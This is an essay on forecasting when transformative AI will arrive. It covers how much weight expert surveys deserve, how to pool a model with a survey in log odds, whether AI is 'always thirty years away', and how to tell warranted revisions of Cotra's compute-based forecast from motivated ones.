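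He also thinks many of the revisions were overdue. Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5x six weeks before the METR report, and then one of 1.7x with its Haiku 5.5 model. Both lie within METR's interval for the index. A forecaster who had believed them needed only a small update for the new measurement of speed. The more important news was that an outside organisation had examined the data and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation.

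## How much weight should expert opinion have?

Forecasters who can't see METR's redacted evidence have to decide how far to trust the people who saw it. Forecasters face a similar decision whenever their model and a survey of experts give different dates. The main surveys published in 2026 have medians in the 2040s and 2050s, later than most recent compute-based forecasts. How much weight these medians should have depends a good deal on the survey questions.

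### Two surveys and their designs

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, has surveyed AI researchers four times. The surveys' main question is about high-level machine intelligence, which *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) lists the years by which respondents thought there was a 50% chance of this happening.

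| Answers from | 50% date | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

AI Impacts published the latest answers only in September 2026, but respondents gave them before 2025, so they had never used Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Claude Code. Extending the trend can't correct for this, because the result depends on which years set the pace. The forecast date would now be about 2033 if it had kept falling by five years a year, as it did from 2023 to 2024, but about 2041 at the pace of 2016 to 2022. One advantage of the survey's age is that a forecaster can update its probability with data from 2025 and 2026 without counting them twice, since respondents can't have known those data.

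The 2024 survey went to 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading venues. According to Portfolio, 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. Staff at the frontier labs are probably under-represented, because the labs now publish less at these venues.

A 10% response rate could bias the results. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes some precautions, such as paying respondents and keeping the invitation vague about the topic. It also reports that people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates responded at 84% of the average rate in 2023 and expected high-level machine intelligence sooner. Correcting for their lower response rate would make the forecast date somewhat earlier.

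The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers answers from April and May 2026. The panelists estimated the probability that most of them will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, then gave a date, assuming that this happens. To qualify, a system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

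The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 and, if it comes, a median date of 2050. Headlines tend to quote the 2050 date, but the probabilities are lower without the assumption that agreement comes.

| By | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall probability reaches 50% around 2057 or 2058. This is approximate because the 80% and the dates are medians that may come from different panelists. The superforecasters on the panel also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047. AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, so its dates would be later without that condition.

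### How the wording changes the answer

In its 2024 survey, AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to estimate either when machines could do every task or when every occupation could be automated. The 50% date for occupations was 2098, 56 years later than the date for tasks. Because the assignment was random, the gap can't come from asking different kinds of people. It is also hard to explain logically, since machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can do the tasks that make up any occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. The researchers don't know why the gap is so large, though they think the definitions and the form of the questions contribute to it.

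AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines both wordings for the 2023 survey.

| 2023 survey | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The combined figures also use a different statistical method, so they aren't a simple average of the other two rows. The task wording, which produced the 2047 date, has received far more publicity. The same population of researchers gave a later date under the other wording, and neither answer is obviously better.

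The Forecasting Research Institute's question asks when the panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence has arrived, so a panelist who expects her colleagues to be slow to recognise it should give a later date than she expects for the technology itself. The published results also give two different definitions of the milestone. One is performance at the 90th percentile in every occupation, and the other, in a footnote, is outperforming the top human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

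An earlier round, in 2025, asked what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that slow, moderate or rapid progress best matched what had happened. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as probabilities, and corrected this after critics objected. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* discusses the mistake. A panelist who answers 23% for one scenario may think there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it, or be certain that about a quarter of the panel will, in which case the chance that most of the panel chooses it is close to zero. One commenter defended the format, saying that asking people what others will say is a common way to get honest answers when their own answers might embarrass them.

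The same panel seems more optimistic about progress when asked about AI's effects. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how AI in 2040 would rank on a scale where electricity is a technology of the century and agriculture is a technology of the millennium. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that AI would rank at agriculture's level or higher. TAI would probably rank near that level. Yet the median expert gives only about a 20% chance that the panel will agree by 2039 that artificial general intelligence exists. Part of the difference arises because the first figure is an average and the second is a median, but a forecaster of TAI would do better to compare her model with the answers about effects.

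Expert forecasts become very early when the definition is looser. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a poll in which the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of the researchers, 22.3% said it already exists and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The poll is small, and some of the disagreement under that definition is about what today's systems can do.

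### Who is asked

In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of the Anthropic staff they surveyed expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports samples of 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, so chance can't explain the gap.

Anthropic's employees see its models before anyone else, which is a good reason to listen to them. But people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join an AI company, and once they join, they mostly talk to colleagues who expect it too. The survey of employees can't separate what they know from what they believed when they arrived. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the same concern about surveys of AI researchers, who may have chosen the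 field because they were optimistic about it. Anthropic could partly test this by asking new employees for their forecasts on their first day and again a year later.

Experts disagree widely even within one panel, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) shows. In 2025, its panelists estimated the chance that AI would solve, or greatly help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of them gave 81% or more and another quarter gave 30% or less, a difference of at least about tenfold in odds. Across all questions, about half the variance came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, so the spread of the experts' best guesses captures only about half of the total variance.

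### How the short-range forecasts turned out

Nobody can score forecasts for 2050 yet, but some of the panel's questions have shorter deadlines. In April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon METR had measured was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a measurement of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

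The experts' figure implies that the horizon would double 1.2 times in 8.4 months, or once every seven months, which is close to METR's long-run trend. At one doubling every four months, the horizon would have reached 6.4 hours by the end of the year. The experts seem to have extended the older, slower trend.

The experts gave AI a 50% chance of reaching an eight-hour horizon by 2030, and the superforecasters gave it the same chance by 2028. Someone who expects a 3.4-hour horizon at the end of 2026 and keeps the same seven-month doubling time would expect eight hours around September 2027. Either the experts' median implies a sharp slowdown after 2026, or the panelists didn't check their eight-hour forecast against their 2026 forecast.

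Experts also underestimated progress in an older forecast. Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which domain experts in the 2022 tournament had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. The experts did better, but both groups were surprised. A single surprise proves little, since about one in twelve events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives an 8.6% chance should happen.

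People who volunteer to forecast AI did better at predicting 2025. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that their combined forecast was about right on benchmark scores and too low on revenue. As a group, they expected human-level AI around 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that those who expected it by 2030 and those who expected it later did about equally well, so the 2025 results are almost no evidence about which group is right in the long run, with a likelihood ratio near one.

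Conditional questions help a survey to stay useful as events overtake it. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that the next few years would compress six years of AI progress into two, and superforecasters gave 8%. The estimate rose to 18% if AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, presumably among the superforecasters, since the experts were already higher. A reader who later learns that the condition holds can use the 18% directly. (The question concerns a threefold acceleration, and METR's estimate for Anthropic was about twofold.)

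### Reasons for and against moving towards the experts

The best reason to give experts weight is that they know things a compute-based model has no input for. An engineer at a lab may know that a training method has stopped working, or that a new one works well, a year before either affects any published trend.

Average forecasts are also often more accurate than the individual forecasts in them, because errors in different directions partly cancel. In 2017, eight members of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute each drew a curve for when artificial general intelligence would arrive, without seeing the others'. The philosopher Toby Ord, who took part, later reported the curves' medians as 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. Their median is 2034 and their mean is about 2041.

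Suppose, for illustration, that transformative AI arrives in 2030. The mean forecast would then be wrong by 11 years, while the typical individual error (the root mean square) would be 20 years. Whenever forecasts differ, the mean's error must be smaller than this typical error. But six of the eight individual forecasts would still be closer than the mean, because the two latest dates make the mean later. The median would be wrong by only four years.

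One reason to give expert opinion less weight is that expertise in building AI isn't expertise in forecasting it. Researchers get quick feedback on whether their experiments work but almost none on whether their forecasts are right. Their forecasts also differ depending on whether they are asked about tasks or occupations, which suggests that many have no settled date in mind. AI Impacts, which surveys these researchers, says there is little reason to think the forecasts highly reliable and recommends treating them as rough estimates. It adds that policymakers have to act on some guess about the future, so a large number of informed guesses is often better than one unacknowledged guess.

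Experts also copy each other. If the errors of N people have a correlation of ρ with each other, their average is as accurate as that of

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent people. With ρ at 0.1, the 1,580 respondents are worth about ten independent ones, and with ρ at 0.3, about three. Asking more researchers would hardly help.

Copying is harder to notice when people defer to each other out of politeness. If each of the eight people in Oxford had moved their date halfway to the group's median before answering, the dates would have ranged from 2029 to about 2057 instead of from 2024 to 2079. An outsider would have seen much closer agreement, although nobody had learned anything about AI. Surveys should therefore ask people what they thought before they took others' opinions into account.

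Some respondents to the 2022 survey may also have repeated Cotra's 2050 estimate as their own view, since her report was well known by then.

### Pooling a model and a survey

Suppose a forecaster's model gives a 60% chance of TAI by some year and a survey, asking about the same event, gives 30%. She can pool them by averaging the log odds, the natural logarithms of the odds:

- The model's odds are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, with a logarithm of 0.41.
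- The survey's odds are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, with a logarithm of −0.85.
- With equal weights the average is −0.22, which gives odds of 0.80 and a probability of about 44%.

Averaging the probabilities directly gives 45%, so the method hardly matters here, but it matters more when a probability is near zero or one. For 1% and 50%, the direct average is about 26% and the log-odds average is 9%, because 1% is much further from 50% in log odds than 10% is.

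Equal weights are right if the two sources are equally reliable. Otherwise the best weight depends on their relative errors and on how much of the error they share. Let r be the survey's typical error in log odds divided by the model's, and ρ the correlation between the two errors. The weight that makes the pooled error smallest is then

survey's weight = (1 − ρr) / (1 + r² − 2ρr)

The next table assumes that the survey's errors are one and a half times as large as the model's.

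| Correlation | Survey's weight | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 50.5% |
| 0.3 | 23% | 52.8% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 55.6% |
| 0.67 | 0% | 60.0% |

If the researchers rely on the same graphs of compute and benchmarks as the model, their survey adds less new information and should get less weight. In the last row, the survey adds no new information.

However, shared sources reduce the weight that the less reliable estimate should get, and that estimate can be the model's. Suppose the researchers have read the model and give equal weight to its forecast and their own knowledge. Their 30% then already includes the model's 60%, so if the forecaster averages the two figures, the model gets three quarters of the total weight. To give the model and the researchers' own knowledge equal weight, she should use the survey's 30% unchanged.

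It isn't obvious whether the survey or the compute model is more reliable in practice. The two wordings of the 2023 survey gave probabilities of about 50% and 20% by around 2050, a factor of four in odds. Cotra's aggressive and conservative inputs gave 45% and 2% by 2036, a factor of 40 in odds. Researchers have since measured the growth rates, which removes part of the model's error, but the compute requirement is still uncertain. For most models, giving the survey between a fifth and a half of the weight seems defensible to me. In the example, this gives a probability of 44% to 54%.

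 The choice of wording matters more. Pooled equally with a model at 60%, the task wording gives 55% and the occupation wording gives 38%.

### Which experts count?

In 2016, AI Impacts' respondents put their 50% date at 2061. A year later, the eight experts in Oxford had a median of 2034. A forecaster who deferred to experts could therefore have moved her date by 27 years by choosing one group over the other. Cotra's 2020 median of 2052 fell between the two dates.

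Ord thinks the Oxford dates have held up well. They are closer than the survey's to most current forecasts, but those forecasts are also opinions, and the outcome isn't known yet. The eight also had sources in common. A couple of leading safety researchers were making the case that year for expecting artificial general intelligence within five years, and DeepMind's Go programs had impressed everyone. And Ord reported the exercise after early dates had become common, when someone who had run a similar exercise with a median of 2070 would have had less reason to bring it up. The Oxford exercise shows that some informed people expected early dates in 2017, but not that a forecaster could have known at the time to trust them over the survey.

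Karnofsky argued in 2021 that no established field of experts studies when AI will transform the economy. AI researchers study how to build systems, and economists study growth, but hardly anyone makes such forecasts professionally. There was therefore no expert consensus for his own forecasts to contradict or rest on. He saw the lack of such a field as a reason for caution, but he didn't think people should wait for a consensus before taking the arguments seriously.

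A forecaster can defer to different people on different inputs. Chip designers know about the price of computation, and METR's staff know what a time horizon measures. Someone who has repeatedly noticed important arguments early may be a good guide to which arguments deserve attention, even if her probabilities are too extreme to adopt.

### Does humility favour the accepted date?

People often tell a forecaster who predicts an unusual date that humility requires her to move back towards the accepted one. In Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an invented character, Chris Humbali, makes such appeals in the name of calibration and intellectual humility. When Yudkowsky says that a mind could run on less computation than a brain uses, Humbali asks how he can be so confident and what happens if he is wrong.

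Yudkowsky replies that being able to imagine an error doesn't make it probable. A wide distribution reflects what the person holding it doesn't know, so it isn't an argument against someone who knows more. If two people have concentrated their probability on different outcomes, he thinks they should look for a test for which their models predict different results.

The logic is right, but an outsider can't use it to tell whose confidence is deserved, because overconfident people also believe they know more than their critics. The outsider needs a track record or the kind of test Yudkowsky recommends.

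Humility also has a different effect from the one its advocates usually want. Suppose a forecaster expects TAI in ten years, with a two-in-three chance that it arrives in 6 to 16 years, a factor of 1.65 either way. If she then admits that she may be further off and widens the factor to 2.7, the range becomes about 4 to 27 years.

| | Median wait | TAI within 5 years | TAI after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
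| Before | 10 years | 8% | 1% |
| After | 10 years | 24% | 14% |

If the wait for TAI follows a log-normal distribution and a forecaster widens her forecast because she might be wrong, very late dates become more likely, but the chance of TAI within five years also triples, and her median stays the same. To move her median towards the accepted date, she needs a reason to think that the people who accept that date know something she doesn't, because the possibility of being wrong applies equally to a forecaster who says 2050. If she has such a reason, the weights from the previous section apply.

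### Adjusting the forecast or adjusting the model

A forecaster who gives experts weight can do so openly, in the step from model output to overall forecast, so that readers who trust the experts more or less can redo that step. Karnofsky's deduction for the burden of proof was a step of this kind. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives a 50% chance by 2034 of AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and 75% by 2045. He says that part of the remaining 25% leaves room for smart people who disagree with him, although he doesn't say how much. The Direct Approach's default inputs give a median of 2036, and *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* notes that this isn't the all-things-considered view of Epoch AI's staff.

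She could instead change the model's inputs until it gives the experts' date. Suppose her model gives 2033 by extending growth of 10.7x a year to Davidson's requirement of 10^36 FLOP, and she wants it to match the 2042 date from AI Impacts' survey. She could raise the requirement to about 4 × 10^45 FLOP, 40,000 times the evolution anchor, or cut growth after 2026 to 2.7x a year. A reader would see the model and the survey agree, and might count them as two pieces of evidence when there is only one. If she then pools them, she counts the survey twice. The model also stops responding properly to new data, because its growth rate is no longer one that anyone measured.

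The same calculation is useful if she does it to understand the disagreement. The 2.7x is close to the rate Cotra expected after 2025, so the researchers' date would make sense if the spending boom were about to end. Robotics may also account for some of the nine years, since the survey covers every task and Davidson covers only cognitive ones. She can look for evidence on both points and change the growth rate if she finds that spending is slowing.

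A forecaster can also ask experts about the model's inputs, as happened in the 2022 tournament. Their answers belong in the model if she chooses the experts and the questions before she sees what date the answers produce.

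## How can a warranted revision be told from a motivated one?

A forecaster who prefers a certain date can fit her model to it without noticing, and some critics suspect that this happened at Open Philanthropy when Cotra wrote her 2020 report. Yudkowsky suggested in 2021 that a model with so many loosely determined inputs could easily arrive at thirty years, the conventional wait in AI forecasts. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) claimed that the organisation's late dates and low estimates of the danger from AI had controlled its funding, and that it had promoted them "at the expense of saner beliefs". He accepted that its staff were earnest, but thought they hadn't realised how hard it was to keep beliefs about AI free of "what plays well with our funders and friends".

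A commenter on Alexander's February 2026 retrospective made the charge more specific. Alexander had blamed the late date on a bad estimate of one input, algorithmic progress. The commenter suggested that social pressure might have more or less fixed the date in advance, so that if Cotra had got algorithmic progress right, she would have adjusted some other input until the date looked reasonable. The commenter was accusing her of the motivated thinking that most people do most of the time, not of deceit.

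Alexander replied that looking into this had made him believe it less. He said Cotra had only one study of algorithmic progress to work from, which left her little freedom to choose a different rate, and that her other inputs were roughly right. (Astral Codex Ten shows that she also knew of a 2013 study of six fields but set it aside because most of it predated deep learning.) The commenter answered that her 2022 update contained about five changes that made the date earlier, and none of them was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. So in 2020 she had other ways to reach an earlier date.

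The simplified formula shows how much adjustment the commenter's story would require. In the next table, the date stays at 2042 and physical compute growth stays at 2.8x a year, while only the rate of algorithmic progress changes.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Compute requirement that still gives 2042 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x, Cotra's rate | 10^35 FLOP | Slightly above the medium-horizon anchor |
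| 1.7x, the rate for image classifiers | 4 × 10^37 FLOP | Slightly below the long-horizon anchor |
| 3.0x, the later measurement | 10^43 FLOP | 100 times the evolution anchor |

Cotra could have cancelled out the 1.7x by giving the long-horizon anchor more weight, and few readers would have found that strange. To cancel out 3x, she would have had to assume a requirement she considered very unlikely. But in her full model, the ceilings on algorithmic progress would have kept the medium-horizon date near 2043 at any of these rates, so she would have had little to adjust. The commenter is right that the model gave her enough freedom to make motivated choices, but we can only guess what she would have done with a different measurement.

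### What people close to Open Philanthropy replied

Yudkowsky invited insiders to prove him wrong. He said he wouldn't be impressed by evidence that Open Philanthropy had tolerated dissent. He wanted to know whether, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, people who forecast earlier dates had controlled substantial funding or Open Philanthropy had used its reputation to promote their views.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a researcher whose former employer had received Open Philanthropy grants conceded part of the factual claim, saying that if one had to ascribe a view to the organisation around 2020, it would be a median of about thirty years. But the researcher didn't think this view had much effect on grants for technical research, because people nearly always choose to act on the early dates, where their work can make more difference.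 Another commenter estimated that most of the money for AI safety went to projects aimed at timelines shorter than thirty years. Karnofsky, who oversaw this work from 2016 to 2022, said he had spent significant time on what to do if only ten, five or three years remained. In 2016 he had written that he would not have made AI such a high priority if he had put the chance of TAI by 2036 below 10%.

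These replies are good evidence against the claim that a 2050 median controlled the funding. They are weaker evidence on whether anyone skewed the median itself, because an organisation can prepare for early dates and still publish a late one that sounds respectable. MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, recalled in reply to Yudkowsky that close advisers to Open Philanthropy had expected AI in 10 to 20 years, and that people around the organisation generally expected it sooner than Cotra's report forecast. In the LessWrong discussion, someone similarly recalled a private talk in 2018 by two speakers whom Open Philanthropy worked closely with or treated as senior advisers. The speakers took early dates seriously but asked the audience to keep this confidential, because they feared others would conclude that AI was important to build but not that it was dangerous.

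Some people near Open Philanthropy probably had earlier dates in private than the ones it published. This fits Yudkowsky's account, but the speakers kept their dates secret for strategic reasons, which is different from fooling themselves. It is also weak evidence about Cotra, who described the model's output as roughly her own view at the time.

Timing provides another check. Davidson's model, which gave a median about ten years earlier than Cotra's, came out two months after ChatGPT but was developed before it, according to someone who worked on the model's engineering. Responding to the suspicion that Open Philanthropy had held the model back until early dates became respectable, this person said that Davidson had the basic model and argument in a spreadsheet by December 2021, spent the next year on features, feedback and robustness checks, and had a nearly final report well before ChatGPT.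 Cotra's own revision came out almost four months before ChatGPT, so neither can have been a response to the change of mood that followed it.

The discussion also shows how easily a story about motives can explain anything. Yudkowsky suspected that the superforecasters of the 2022 tournament had given late dates because they sensed that Open Philanthropy wanted to hear them. One participant pointed out that the opposite story is just as plausible, since a funder might want outside forecasts more extreme than its own to make itself look moderate. The superforecasters had expected the largest training run to cost $35 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2030, whereas Cotra had expected $1 billion by 2025. If they had been imitating their supposed patron, they would have forecast far more spending. (Open Philanthropy gave no money specifically for the tournament, though it later recommended $6.3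 million for the organisers' further research.)

Critics also accuse forecasters of opposite motives. Astral Codex Ten lists the complaints that forecasters push artificial general intelligence back to a time when nobody can check, and that they pull it forward so that they will live forever. If a late date shows a wish to seem respectable and an early one shows a wish for attention or immortality, then the likelihood ratio is one for every date, and the date can't help us tell whether a forecast is motivated.

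The charge is also easier to make if the date was wrong, and nobody knows yet whether it was. Matthew Barnett replied that a median around 2050 is still reasonable for Cotra's strict definition of TAI, and put his own median at about 2045. Accuracy wouldn't show whether a forecast was motivated, since an honest forecast can be badly wrong and a motivated one can be right.

### Cotra's own account of the pressures

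In her 2022 update, Cotra discussed her possible biases and found some in each direction. The one that worried her most could make her revise too little. The further she moved from her published date, the more people would doubt her past judgement, so she might get the most credit by holding on to some hope that she had been right.

But most of the people she spent time with already thought TAI was close, a belief that helped justify their choice to work on AI risk. Her own career decisions since 2020 also looked better if TAI was coming soon. For two years she had constantly heard that her dates were too late and hardly ever that they were too early, although most economists and machine-learning researchers would have said they were too early. She admitted that she was less curious about their objections than she probably should have been, and that she spent most of her time picturing worlds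 in which AI moves fast.

The commenter on Alexander's retrospective found it suspicious that Cotra's forecast had moved in the same direction as opinion around her. She had said her changes came mostly from thinking more and talking to people, and less from events, so there was no obvious reason for them to match that opinion. Carlsmith, who had put the risk of catastrophe from AI at about 5% in another Open Philanthropy report, also later moved his estimate in the same direction as prevailing opinion.

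A revision that follows the prevailing mood is more suspicious the less likely an honest forecaster was to make it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a motivated forecaster would have moved with the mood 90% of the time. If an honest forecaster was equally likely to move either way, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, which raises a 25% suspicion of motivated adjustment to 37.5%. But GPT-3 and the success of scaling probably influenced both Cotra and the people around her. If that made an honest forecaster 75% likely to move with the mood, the ratio is 1.2 and the suspicion rises only to 29%. Carlsmith's revision adds less evidence than an independent case would, because he worked at the same organisation as Cotra and talked to many of the same people.

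### Is AI always thirty years away?

Yudkowsky's remark about thirty years refers to the claim that forecasters always put strong AI about thirty years away, which he calls Platt's law after the writer Charles Platt. If forecasters do this, they seem to be choosing a wait that is short enough to be interesting but too long for anyone to hold them to it.

The historical data support only a looser version of the law. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI. Over a third put it 16 to 25 years after the prediction, so the most common wait was closer to twenty years than thirty, and most predictions fell outside that range. They also tested whether people tend to predict that AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives, and found no evidence of this. Recent surveys don't fit the law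 at all. The typical predicted wait in AI Impacts' surveys fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024.

Even a perfect thirty-year pattern wouldn't show that anyone had done anything wrong. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI has the same chance p of arriving each year, given that it hasn't arrived yet. Her median is thirty years away if

(1 − p)^30 = 0.5

which gives p = 2.28%. If a year passes without AI and she learns nothing else, p is still 2.28% and the median is still thirty years away. She says 2050 in 2020, 2060 in 2030 and 2070 in 2040.

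Her forecasts nevertheless satisfy the zero-expectation rule. In 2020 she gives AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. It has a 2.28% chance of arriving within a year, which would raise her probability to 100%. Otherwise she has 29 years left instead of 30, and her probability falls to 48.8%. The weighted average is 0.0228 × 100% + 0.9772 × 48.8%, or 50%. Her median moves a year later nearly every time because the evidence is nearly always slightly disappointing, but this is balanced by a small chance of a very large surprise.

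Armstrong and Sotala found that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts. This suggests that neither group had much information about how far away AI was, and someone without such information should predict roughly the same remaining wait every year. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* notes that people put powered flight and nuclear weapons fifty years away when they were two years away. A forecaster who assumes a constant yearly chance will make the same mistake, because her method gives her no way to detect that the event is near.

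A compute-based forecast should predict a shorter wait as time passes, because it estimates how far compute and algorithms still have to go. If both grow as expected, a forecast of 30 years made in 2020 should become about 20 years in 2030. A modeller whose predicted date moves back a year every year needs to explain which measurement was worse than she expected.

Some drift is still normal, because each year without TAI rules out the lowest remaining compute requirements. In the earlier example, a forecaster gave an 80% chance that TAI takes less than twelve orders of magnitude more compute than the largest runs of 2020, and spread this evenly over the range. At 3.6x growth per year, her 2020 median is mid-2033. By 2026, compute has grown by 3.3 orders of magnitude. If TAI hasn't arrived, she has to drop the 22% she put on that part of the range and scale up the rest, which moves her median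 to mid-2036. The median moves three years later over those six years even though she made no error. If she had instead assumed the same chance of TAI every year, it would have moved six years later.

A compute model can also drift because of how the forecaster sets the requirement. Cotra judged that machine learning was about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, based on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. *Open Thread 422* relays David Schneider-Joseph's observation that most of these comparisons had little to do with the algorithms of 2020 and would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later.

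If the same comparisons give the same requirement every year, then algorithmic progress never reduces it. Physical compute still closes the gap, so the date recedes only in part:

years of drift per year = log10(algorithmic growth) / log10(growth of effective compute)

The drift is 0.2 years per year with Cotra's growth rates of 1.3x for algorithms and 2.8x for physical compute, and 0.46 with the measured rates of 3.0x and 3.6x. If someone redid the estimate from the same comparisons every year, her forecast date would therefore recede at up to about half the speed of Platt's law because of the method alone. She can avoid this by keeping the 2020 requirement and subtracting the progress since then.

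### Would the same reason count if it moved the date the other way?

The simplest test is to ask whether the forecaster would still have accepted a piece of evidence if it had moved the forecast date in the opposite direction. For example, a forecaster discovers that her reference chip was out of date and that a dollar bought more computation than she thought. If she would also have corrected the price had a dollar bought less than she thought, she has a good reason for the revision.

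Cotra's 2020 adjustment to algorithmic progress does less well on this test. She lowered the measured rate because image classification is a narrow problem, but didn't raise it in response to Hernandez and Brown's reasons for thinking it too low. She was open about using her judgement, and the test can't show whether she weighed both arguments fairly and found hers stronger.

It also misses bias in how the forecaster looks for errors. Suppose a model contains ten mistakes, five that each make the forecast date a year too early and five that each make it a year too late. The forecaster would like an earlier date, so she looks harder for mistakes that make it too late. She finds four of those and two of the other kind. All six corrections are right, and she would defend each of them whichever way it moved the date. But together they move the date two years earlier, when correcting all ten mistakes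 would have left it unchanged.

A fair search for mistakes is therefore as important as fair reasons for revising, and Cotra's account of the criticism she received suggests that her search was one-sided. She says Carl Shulman helped prompt three of her changes, with Christiano also contributing to one of them and Kokotajlo to another. Shulman and Kokotajlo had been urging her to adopt earlier dates. Their arguments may all be right, but people who argued for later dates had much less chance to influence her. A forecaster can partly correct this imbalance by paying critics on both sides to look for mistakes and publishing how many each side found.

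### Does the revision predict anything new?

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos distinguished changes to a theory that lead to new predictions, some of which come true, from changes that only reconcile it with what has already happened. The same distinction applies to forecasting models. If a forecaster's date passes without TAI and she responds by raising the compute requirement tenfold, she has explained the failure, but she could do the same every few years unless the higher requirement implies something else she can check.

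The assumption behind the brain comparisons could be checked if someone stated it precisely. In the LessWrong discussion, a defender of Cotra's method describes the assumption as the gap between natural and human designs being about the same across fields at a given time. This implies that human designs catch up with nature at similar rates in every field, which researchers could test by repeating the comparison for the technology of 1950 or 2000. The defender considered the existing support, an eight-page document, small and fragile.

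The claim looks doubtful for some of Cotra's comparisons. At her estimate of one doubling every two and a half years, computation per dollar improves 256-fold in twenty years, whereas a solar panel that turns a fifth of sunlight into electricity can never become more than five times as efficient. The claim might hold for other measures, such as cost, but the forecaster would have to choose the measures before looking at the results.

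Yudkowsky raised the problem of adjustable inputs again with Kokotajlo, who had at the time replaced the values he disagreed with in Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why, if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, forecasters don't admit that they start with an intuition and then look for inputs to match. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, and that he didn't think they had come first. But he agreed that people tend to fit models to their intuitions, and said that his own intuitions still play a central role.

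This is a reasonable way to use a model, as long as the forecaster doesn't present its output as independent support for the intuition. Later evidence can also support a choice of inputs. Kokotajlo's low requirement implied that AI systems would become very useful after a few more orders of magnitude of compute, while a forecaster who relied on the evolution anchor had no reason to expect that. The progress since 2020 is therefore evidence for his inputs, whatever his reasons for choosing them.

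### Fixing the rules or hiding the result

A forecaster can make motivated adjustment harder by deciding before the evidence comes in how she will revise. Suppose that in 2020 she had written down that she would move her rate of algorithmic progress halfway, on a log scale, to the first good estimate for language models. When the estimate of 3x appeared in 2024, the rule would have raised her rate from 1.3x to √(1.3 × 3), or about 2x a year. With physical compute growing at 2.8x, the wait for twelve orders of magnitude would have become 16.2 years, moving the date from 2042 to 2036. She could still have decided that the rule was bad and gone further, but readers could have seen how much of the revision followed from the rule and how much she chose afterwards.

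A forecaster who wants to keep her views private can still commit to them. One participant in the LessWrong discussion, remembering the confidential talk in 2018, wished that people would publish hashes of such beliefs. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a text. Nobody can work out the text from the code, but once the author releases the text, anyone can check that it produces the same code. A hash published in 2018 would prove that the forecaster had written down an early date for transformative AI by then. She would also need to say how many hashes she had published, because she could have made several with different dates and revealed only the best one.

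Physicists often hide the result from themselves during an analysis. Robert MacCoun, a psychologist, and Saul Perlmutter, a physicist, recommended the practice to other fields in *Blind analysis* (2015). For example, a computer program adds a secret number to the measurements. The researchers look for errors and settle on their methods without knowing the true result. They remove the number only when they are satisfied with the analysis, and they accept whatever comes out. This prevents them from checking an unwelcome result more carefully than a welcome one.

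In a compute-based forecast, a colleague could add the same secret number, between −15 and 15, to every year that the model displays. If the forecaster sees 2045, the true output could be anything from 2030 to 2060, so she can't adjust the model until the date looks respectable and then stop. But she can still see whether a change makes the date earlier or later. If she prefers earlier dates, hiding the true date doesn't stop her from accepting more of the corrections that make it earlier.

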